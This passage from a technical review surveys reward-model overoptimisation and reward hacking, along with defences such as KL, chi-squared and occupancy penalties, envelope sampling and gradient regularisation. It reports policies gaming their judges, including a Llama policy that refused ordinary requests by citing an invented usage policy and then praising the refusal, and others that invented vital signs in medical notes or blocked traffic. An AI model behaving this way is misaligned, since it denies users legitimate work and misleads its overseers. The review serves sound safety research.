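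If such errors are the cause, new comparisons should help. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times, on fresh data from the current policy, while the policy covers a total distance d. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). The total is the original gold score plus bd log k. Gao and colleagues projected this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

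### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In separate runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early.

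At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as the reweighting formula would suggest, but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the gap between the two scores was larger than without the penalty.

Early stopping is still useful if developers know when to stop. In this experiment the gold score showed where the peak was, but developers without a gold model would need people to grade outputs at several stages of training. The penalty doesn't remove the need for human grading, because developers still have to choose its coefficient.

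The researchers warn that the result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Even the runs without a KL penalty had some restraint, because PPO discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows its drift from the original. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers say they don't know why.

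### Why KL divergence is a poor measure across methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and overoptimised more slowly per nat. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning without a penalty, because each step starts from a policy that has already moved.

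Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either score. For example, if a model starts every answer with a greeting that the reference uses once in a thousand answers, this adds 6.9 nats and may leave the quality unchanged. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

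Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. A KL budget that is safe for best-of-n may therefore be far too tight for reinforcement learning.

### Does a stronger penalty help with newer models?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with language models as judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores and then trained policies against them. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while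 their gold scores fell. The larger of these judges led to higher peak gold scores and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

They then tested whether a KL penalty would help, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. They compared no penalty with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking in every case. A large enough coefficient would have prevented it by keeping the policy very close to the reference, so the finding applies only to the range they tested. The coefficients also can't be used directly in the formula for π*, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers.

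Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the gold scores were initially promising. One with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained against it earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read the Llama policy's answers, they found refusals that cited an invented usage policy and then praised the refusal itself. For example, the response to a request for a 350-word essay on successful habits cited a made-up rule against writing essays.

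The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The omitted variable was whether the answer did what the user asked, and the gold judge's score failed to capture it too. Gao and colleagues had noted that their experiment left out this kind of error, where the graders' labels differ from what people want. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs, so the results don't show whether one would have kept the policy answering questions.

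A penalty was more useful in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems, and the policy learned to fool it with excess brackets and formatting tags. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the problems before training. It solved 1.9% after training without a penalty and 55.5% after training with a KL penalty. The omitted variable was correctness, even though the judge was given the right answer.

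That result alone doesn't contradict the early-stopping account, because stopping the unpenalised run early might also have avoided the collapse. A second experiment tests that account better. The researchers trained policies to follow general instructions, stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

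| Parameters in the policy | Before reinforcement learning | No protection | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty added 4 to 9 percentage points even though all the runs stopped early, which suggests that it improved the path of training as well as its endpoint. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several strengths for each form of protection and kept the best. Their models, tasks and judges also differ from those of Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, so we can't tell from the comparison why the penalty helped in one setting and not in the others.

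### Moving the reference, or dropping it

The last two columns of the table show alternatives to a fixed penalty. With reference resets, developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy and continue training. In theory, this should be equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after i rounds the optimum is the original reference multiplied by exp(i × r/β) and rescaled. A single round with a penalty coefficient of β/i gives the same policy.

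Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than any fixed coefficient they tried. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. A model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed penalty. Resets were also clearly better for two of the other three models, while the fourth did about equally well either way (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without).

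Their explanation is that reward-model errors often form narrow spikes, where a small change in the answer greatly changes its score. Longer training within each round tends to move the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. In one run, the reward model's error on the policy's own answers fell as the gradient (how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters) shrank. So two methods with the same theoretical optimum can reach different true rewards because their training follows different paths. However, resets need many more training steps.

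Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly, by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the proxy reward. It does not use a reference policy. It had the highest win rates in the table and raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 55.5% to 67.8%. It favours regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate, whereas a KL penalty also discourages changes unrelated to the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong. Their mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, while a language model's actions are discrete words.

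### How large a KL budget the data can support

The more a reward model has learned, the further a policy should be able to move before overoptimising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on both the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain over the reference is then at most

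σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the same √(2 KL) limit that applies to any variable with normal tails. The part with M follows from how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt. The policy has no information about other answers to that prompt, so it can do no better than choose the best of these relevant answers. The best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

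If M is 100,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the limit on the gain stops rising at a KL budget of about 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful budget by only 2.3 nats and raise the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to about 4.4σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget with log M. A larger budget brings no further gain in their model and may cause overoptimisation in practice.

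The bound explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the expected proxy reward raises the expected true reward by the same amount. Actual reward models are worse than this ideal, and may give high scores to unfamiliar answers when they should give them average scores.

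To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to make up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. A formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, leaving tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

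### Length as a visible omitted variable

Answer length is easier to measure than most of what a reward model misses. Graders often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The omitted variable is then whether the length suits the question. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

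We can use the Gaussian formula to estimate how a penalty affects this drift. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy reward and a standard deviation of 40 words, the average answer becomes 40 words longer at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference policy. At 0.5 nats, it is still 20 words longer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied answer length in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which can be rearranged to express the reward as β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on human comparisons,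 by making the difference between the two answers' log-ratios predict which answer people preferred.

DPO builds the KL penalty into its loss, but overoptimisation still occurs. Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with seven KL coefficients. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. As the KL budget grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. With loose budgets, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under one of the three methods.

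Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length predicted the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference. Length explained a larger share of the change in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and a larger share under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. Policies changed less under tight budgets, so their answers were not necessarily longer overall. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on the simplest features that predict preferences. If so, a tight penalty gives less protection to an omitted variable that is easy to change than the small KL divergence suggests.

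Developers can add length to the objective once they notice the problem, but this does not correct for other omitted variables. When Rafailov and colleagues added it for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model performed worse than the standard version at small KL budgets and still overoptimised at larger ones.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent this overfitting. They propose chi-squared preference optimisation, which changes one line of DPO to regularise the policy with the chi-squared divergence as well. One line is enough because DPO uses the regularisation penalty only to convert probability ratios into rewards.

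The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limited the shift in an omitted variable, also limits the damage from a reward model's errors. Let e(y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates answer y. Its average under the new policy satisfies

E_π[e] ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(E_ref[e²])

The first factor limits how much optimisation can magnify the proxy's typical error on the reference's answers. The second factor is that error, which developers can estimate by grading a sample. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can still often give an answer that the reference gives very rarely.

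The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. Suppose that β = 1 and that an answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy earns 10 more units of reward than any other. With a KL penalty, the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability grows exponentially with the reward, so this answer's probability rises to about 2.2%. With a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence, which is about equal to the KL penalty for small changes, the ratio grows only linearly, so the probability rises to about 11 in a million.

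Huang and colleagues prove that their method performs well if the training data cover one good policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability. The data don't have to cover every policy that the optimiser might choose. This theoretical guarantee is stronger than KL regularisation's, but if the rare answer really is 10 units better, the chi-squared penalty also keeps the policy from using it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later tested a chi-squared penalty in language-model training and simulated control tasks.

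### Labelling the answers that optimisation will favour

The other way to reduce the error is to correct the proxy before optimisation magnifies it. But a sample of ordinary answers may contain none that the proxy overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which picks answers for experts to label, favouring those that could become common after training. For each answer, the method finds the highest probability it could have under any reward function reasonably close to the current judge, then samples answers in proportion to these probabilities.

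One test used general-knowledge questions where the user first expressed belief in a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer, and it initially chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user and did not score correctness. At the KL-penalised optimum with a coefficient of 0.25, the model chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. A penalty of this strength was too weak to protect correctness when the judge rewarded agreement with a mistaken user.

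Expert labels for 256 answers drawn from the original model reduced the error only to about 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct. The same number of labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Half of the envelope-sampled answers were wrong, so the experts found many more of the judge's mistakes.

In a more realistic test, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure, but did not check whether anyone had mentioned these readings, so the omitted variable was truthfulness. Before training, 1.6% of the notes contained at least three invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes and then trained the model with DPO. This share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original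 model and fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

Another language model graded the notes, so physicians might have found errors that it missed. The experiments also don't test a KL penalty as an alternative to envelope sampling. The theory assumes KL-penalised training throughout, and the main comparisons vary only which answers receive expert labels. These comparisons show that better labels can protect an omitted variable when anchoring alone does not. They don't show whether a stronger penalty could have done the same without losing the gains in completeness.

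## Traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators: penalising actions or the states they lead to

In a simulator, unlike in training against a learned reward model, researchers can choose the omitted variable, optimise a reward that leaves it out, and measure how it changes. Simulators also involve long sequences of decisions, so the effects of a small change in behaviour can build up.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used simulators of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment to compare two ways of measuring distance from a reference policy. An action-level penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state that the optimised policy visits. An occupancy penalty compares their occupancy measures, which are the share of time each policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. Two policies can choose nearly the same action in every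 state and still reach very different states.

### What the policies did without a penalty

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars near a highway on-ramp, while a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter. The proxy uses average speed, so it omits the time that cars spend waiting on the ramp. Without a penalty, the controlled car on the ramp stopped permanently and blocked the cars behind it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which had already used these simulators to study reward hacking, explains why this raises the proxy reward. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so average speed rises if highway cars never have to slow down for merging traffic. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380.

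In the epidemic simulator, the policy adjusts lockdown restrictions in response to test results. The omitted variable is the political cost of its decisions. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the proxy and true rewards both give infections a weight of 10, a lower level of restrictions 0.1, and smooth changes 0.01. The true reward also gives political cost a weight of 10. A policy trained on the proxy kept strict restrictions even when few people were infected, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The true reward fell from −12.26 to −29.57.

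In the glucose simulator, the policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of treatment. Without a penalty, the policy saved money but harmed patients' health. The true reward fell from −72,600 under the reference policy to −599,000, which is about eight times the risk score. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* had used the same simulator with the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of insulin and hospital visits as the omitted variable. There, a larger policy reduced the risk of low blood sugar further than a smaller one but used so much insulin that its treatment cost more overall.

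Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward depends on how many tomatoes have water. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to have water. Without a penalty, the robot exploited the sprinkler and left tomatoes dry, and the true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

These collapses show what a strong optimiser can do to an omitted variable, but not how often this happens, because the researchers tuned the training settings mainly so that the unpenalised policy would exploit the proxy. Otherwise, a penalty would have had nothing to prevent.

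### When a reward counts as a proxy

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this idea. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

r = E_ref[Z_proxy × Z_true]

Here each Z is a reward minus its mean under the reference policy, divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

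The definition allows the two rewards to disagree by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so that case barely affects the correlation between speed and commute time. The definition excludes a reward that opposes the designer's aims from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, because such a reward isn't a proxy, though maximising it would also do harm.

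A learned reward model can qualify too. If its mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

The definition compares total true reward, so an individual omitted variable can get worse without reward hacking. For example, the recommender's first steps toward higher revenue and engagement lowered diversity and well-being but raised the true reward.

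### A lower limit on the true reward

Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives a limit on how badly a policy can do by the true reward:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are relative to the reference and measured in standard deviations under the reference. The chi-squared divergence is between the policies' occupancy measures.

The proof looks at the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, Z_proxy − r Z_true. Under the reference, its mean is zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step that limits the shift in any omitted variable, its mean under a new policy π is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Therefore

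E_π[Z_proxy] − r E_π[Z_true] ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

and rearranging this gives the theorem.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy gains 1 standard deviation of proxy reward. If chi-squared is 1, the square root is 0.6, so the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 4, the square root is 1.2 and the lower bound is −0.25. The theorem then doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it does guarantee that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations.

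Liu, Sun and Zheng derive a tighter limit by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The table compares the two limits for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.

| Chi-squared | Limit from Theorem 5.1 | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
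| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both limits are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The tighter formula therefore guarantees a larger improvement in some cases, but only where Theorem 5.1 already guarantees one.

No policy can gain more than √χ² standard deviations of proxy reward, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the reference. This fraction is 60% when the correlation is 0.8 and 95% when it is 0.3, so with a weak proxy, almost all of the movement away from the reference has to go toward raising the proxy reward.

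The theorem suggests maximising

expected proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference. The coefficient λ falls as the correlation rises, reaching zero for a perfect proxy.

### How small changes in action add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.0001 chance at each step of entering a bad state that it never leaves, and optimisation raises this chance to 0.001. The action-level penalty is only about 0.0014 nats a step, but the chance of entering the bad state within 1,000 steps rises from 9.5% to 63%.

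Laidlaw and colleagues describe a similar result in the insulin simulator, where a policy's doses stayed close to the reference policy's in every state but tended to be slightly smaller. The shortfalls accumulated, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

The change in the example does show up in the KL divergence between whole trajectories. The new policy takes about 632 steps on average before it enters the bad state or runs out of time, and at 0.0014 nats per step the divergence adds up to about 0.9 nats. This is close to the minimum, because no policy could raise the probability of entering the bad state from 9.5% to 63% with a divergence below 0.87 nats. Averaged over the 1,000 steps, the same divergence is only 0.0009 nats per step.

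A designer who caps the summed KL divergence at half a nat would therefore prevent this change. If the designer uses a penalty instead, the coefficient needed depends on how the reward accumulates. If the agent earns one unit of proxy reward once, for entering the bad state, its expected reward rises by 0.54, and a coefficient of 0.61 on the summed KL is enough to outweigh the gain. If it earns one unit for every step it spends there, the total reward also grows with the number of steps. The share of time in the bad state rises from 5% to 37%, so the average reward per step rises by 0.32, and the coefficient would have to exceed 360. Using sums instead of averages doesn't help here, because it multiplies both the reward and the penalty by 1,000.

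An occupancy penalty compares the 5% with the 37% directly. Their chi-squared divergence is about 2.2, and its square root is about 1.5, so a coefficient of 0.21 is enough to offset the gain of 0.32. If the trajectory were ten times as long and the chances per step ten times smaller, this coefficient would stay the same, but the action-level coefficient would have to rise to about 3,600.

Theorem A.5 generalises this problem to any penalty that measures the distance between action distributions with an f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared), averages it over time with later steps discounted, and applies an increasing function to the result. For every such penalty and every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference on the penalised objective but gets a lower true reward.

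The proof uses an agent that starts in a good state and has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one, which the proxy rates as good. The new policy doubles the chance of this move relative to the reference policy. As the horizon lengthens, both the chance and the average penalty shrink toward zero, yet the agent spends about two-thirds of its time in these two states in the bad one, compared with half under the reference policy.

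The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that large harm is likely. In this construction the true reward falls by (1 − r)/6 standard deviations in the long-horizon limit, or about 0.03 when the correlation r is 0.8. The proof also relies on choosing the environment after the penalty is fixed. A designer who knows how long the agent will act could compensate with a larger coefficient.

The two penalties are equal for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, because the model doesn't influence which prompts it receives and only its answers can change. For KL, they are also equal if each token (the small unit of text that a model writes at a time) counts as a separate action and the per-token penalties are summed over the answer.

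### Estimating where a policy goes

Designers can usually calculate action probabilities exactly, but they can't calculate how often a policy visits each state in a complex simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO. Each round has four steps:

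1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to predict which policy each record came from.
3. Use its output d to reduce the proxy reward of each of the current policy's records.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the reduced rewards, and repeat.

If a situation appears nine times as often under the current policy as under the reference, an ideal discriminator gives odds of nine to one and outputs d = log 9. The exponential of d is the occupancy ratio used in the chi-squared penalty. For that penalty, the reward reduction in step 3 is λ/√χ² times this ratio, minus a constant, where χ² is estimated from the same discriminator outputs. For a KL penalty, the reduction is λ × d.

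In the glucose simulator, the researchers compared the discriminator's output with the exact log-ratio and found a good match. Liu, Sun and Zheng, however, found that the original method updated the discriminator too few times per round, so its estimates were inaccurate and the policy still visited some situations that the reference never did. More discriminator training greatly reduced this. Accurate estimates can require a lot of data, though. In their bound on the estimation error, the part that depends on the sample shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

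### Results with each penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds for each penalty and coefficient. They also ran a language-model experiment that used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy started from the reference, a version trained to imitate good answers.

The table gives the median true reward and the standard deviation across seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher rewards are better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

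| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
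| State occupancy KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – |
| Reference policy | −2.28 ± 0.00 | −12.26 ± 0.00 | −72.6 ± 0.0 | 16.37 ± 0.00 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the median run. With the action-level penalties, the epidemic and glucose policies performed only about as well as the reference. In the glucose simulator, the state-action chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Patients were healthier than under the reference, even though the proxy prioritised cost.

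Occupancy penalties had a much smaller advantage in traffic, where the best of them reached −1.15, compared with −1.29 for the action-level chi-squared penalty. The state-only chi-squared penalty did worse there than either action-level penalty. The state-only KL penalty had a median of −1.34 and a spread of 22.6, which is about the spread that a blocked ramp in one of five runs would produce.

In the epidemic simulator, the best penalty was KL on the states, so chi-squared was not always better. KL on the states kept the policy away from extreme lockdowns but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available from the true reward. Thomas Kwa and colleagues object that KL on occupancy measures still has KL's weakness against heavy-tailed errors.

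Episode length explains only part of the pattern. In the versions Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, an episode lasts 5,760 steps for glucose, 300 for traffic and 192 for the epidemic. The large advantage in the glucose simulator fits the argument about accumulating changes. But action-level penalties also failed to improve the epidemic policy, even though its episodes were the shortest.

In the tomato grid, the best action-level penalty scored 6.33 and the best occupancy penalty scored 9.17. A policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54, so its score is not a strict upper limit.

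For the language model, both kinds of penalty raised the true reward slightly above the reference's, and the main benefit of chi-squared was avoiding a failure that occurred in one KL run. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference's. The five models trained with chi-squared won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. Four of the five trained with KL did about as well, but the other exploited the proxy and won only 11.9%.

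The true reward in this experiment is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also omits variables. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit it too.

### Choosing the coefficient without seeing the true reward

The results table uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not observe. Liu, Sun and Zheng object to this, and the full results show how much it matters.

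With the state-action chi-squared penalty in the traffic simulator, a coefficient of 0.00004 gave a true reward of −1,150. At a quarter of that coefficient, the true reward was −54,350 and the penalty gave almost no protection. In the glucose simulator, the same kind of penalty improved on the reference policy at coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. At 0.0025 and 0.05, patients were worse off than under the reference policy.

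The language-model results were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient with chi-squared than with KL. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat the reference policy at only two, 0.025 and 0.08. A designer who had to guess the coefficient would have been much safer with chi-squared.

The results also suggest a rule for setting λ that can be applied without measuring the true reward. With λ at a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, policies trained with the state-action chi-squared penalty would have done at least as well as the reference policy in all three simulators and the tomato grid. The gain was large everywhere except in the epidemic simulator, where it was negligible (−12.18 against −12.26). This is encouraging, but the rule was chosen after seeing the true rewards, and nobody has tested it on new tasks.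 Under the theorem, a coefficient this small would be appropriate only for a correlation of about 0.98.

A stronger penalty was not always safer, contrary to the theory. If λ equals the proxy's full standard deviation, the penalty is at least as large as any gain in proxy reward a policy could achieve, so an exact optimiser would have no reason to leave the reference. At this strength, the state-action penalty produced a true reward of −113,300 in the glucose simulator, compared with −72,600 for the reference. The policies also moved away from the reference in traffic and the tomato grid, but there they happened to improve. Errors in the discriminator or the policy updates must have caused these departures, and the theorem doesn't protect against such errors.

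Even with perfect training, there may be no good coefficient. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in several gridworlds, using a safe initial policy as the reference. The researchers trained one policy on the true reward and another on the observed reward, which it learned to exploit. In many cases, no coefficient would rank the policy with the higher true reward above both the reference and the exploiting policy.

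To see why, suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 0, the good policy earns 1 at a distance of 1, and the exploiting policy earns 5 at a distance of 3. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty coefficient is below 1, and it beats the exploiting policy only if the coefficient is above 2, because the penalty on two extra units of distance must outweigh four extra units of reward. No coefficient meets both conditions. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 6, any coefficient between 0.8 and 1 would work. Anchoring therefore depends on harmful policies being far enough from the reference relative to the proxy reward they earn.

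The gridworld test compares only fixed policies, so some intermediate policy might still beat both the reference and the exploiting one.

### Where the reference gives no guidance

Theorem 5.1 applies only if the reference policy has some chance of visiting every state-action pair that the new policy visits. Otherwise chi-squared is infinite, and the correlation contains no information about the pairs the reference never visits. The theory therefore forbids such pairs, which also prevents any improvement that depends on doing something entirely new.

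The actual training method is more permissive. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. In the epidemic simulator, the cap was 0.1 per step, slightly more than the proxy's standard deviation of 0.08. A situation that the reference never encounters should carry an infinite penalty, but the cap limited this penalty to 0.1. Caps ten times larger or smaller made little difference to the results in any simulator.

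The theorem can also fail to guarantee any improvement when every state is familiar. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy raises the theorem's lower bound above zero. In one such case, the correlation is 0.5 and the policy chooses between two actions in two-thirds of situations. The reference policy picks each action half the time. The better action earns 1 on both rewards, while the worse one earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of −1. In the remaining third, the policy has no choice, the proxy reward is −1 and the true reward is 0.

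Always choosing the better action raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.60. Much of the proxy's variation comes from situations that the policy can't affect, which weakens the correlation without making the choice riskier.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue from their experiments that the limit can often rise above zero in realistic tasks. The improvements in true reward are consistent with this but don't prove it, since the true reward can rise while the limit stays negative. A designer who wanted to check would need to estimate r, and could do so by having people grade a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The sample would have to include enough of the rare cases that optimisation later makes common.

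Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with an assumed correlation. They choose that correlation using the policy's worst-case reward, so they don't need to observe the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, which is unsurprising because their method optimises for this, and remained competitive in true reward.

A variant of their method uses a list of features that might matter, such as infections and the level of restrictions. In the epidemic simulator, the training list leaves out political cost. The variant performed worse when the researchers evaluated policies on the features of the true reward, including those missing from the training list. The version without a feature list was hardly affected. A defence that requires designers to name what matters can fail as the original proxy did, by leaving something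 important out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference to find mistakes in the proxy rather than to restrict the policy. They show an evaluator pairs of trajectories, one from the reference and one from the policy trained on the current proxy. They then add a correction to the proxy to make it agree with the evaluator, and repeat the process.

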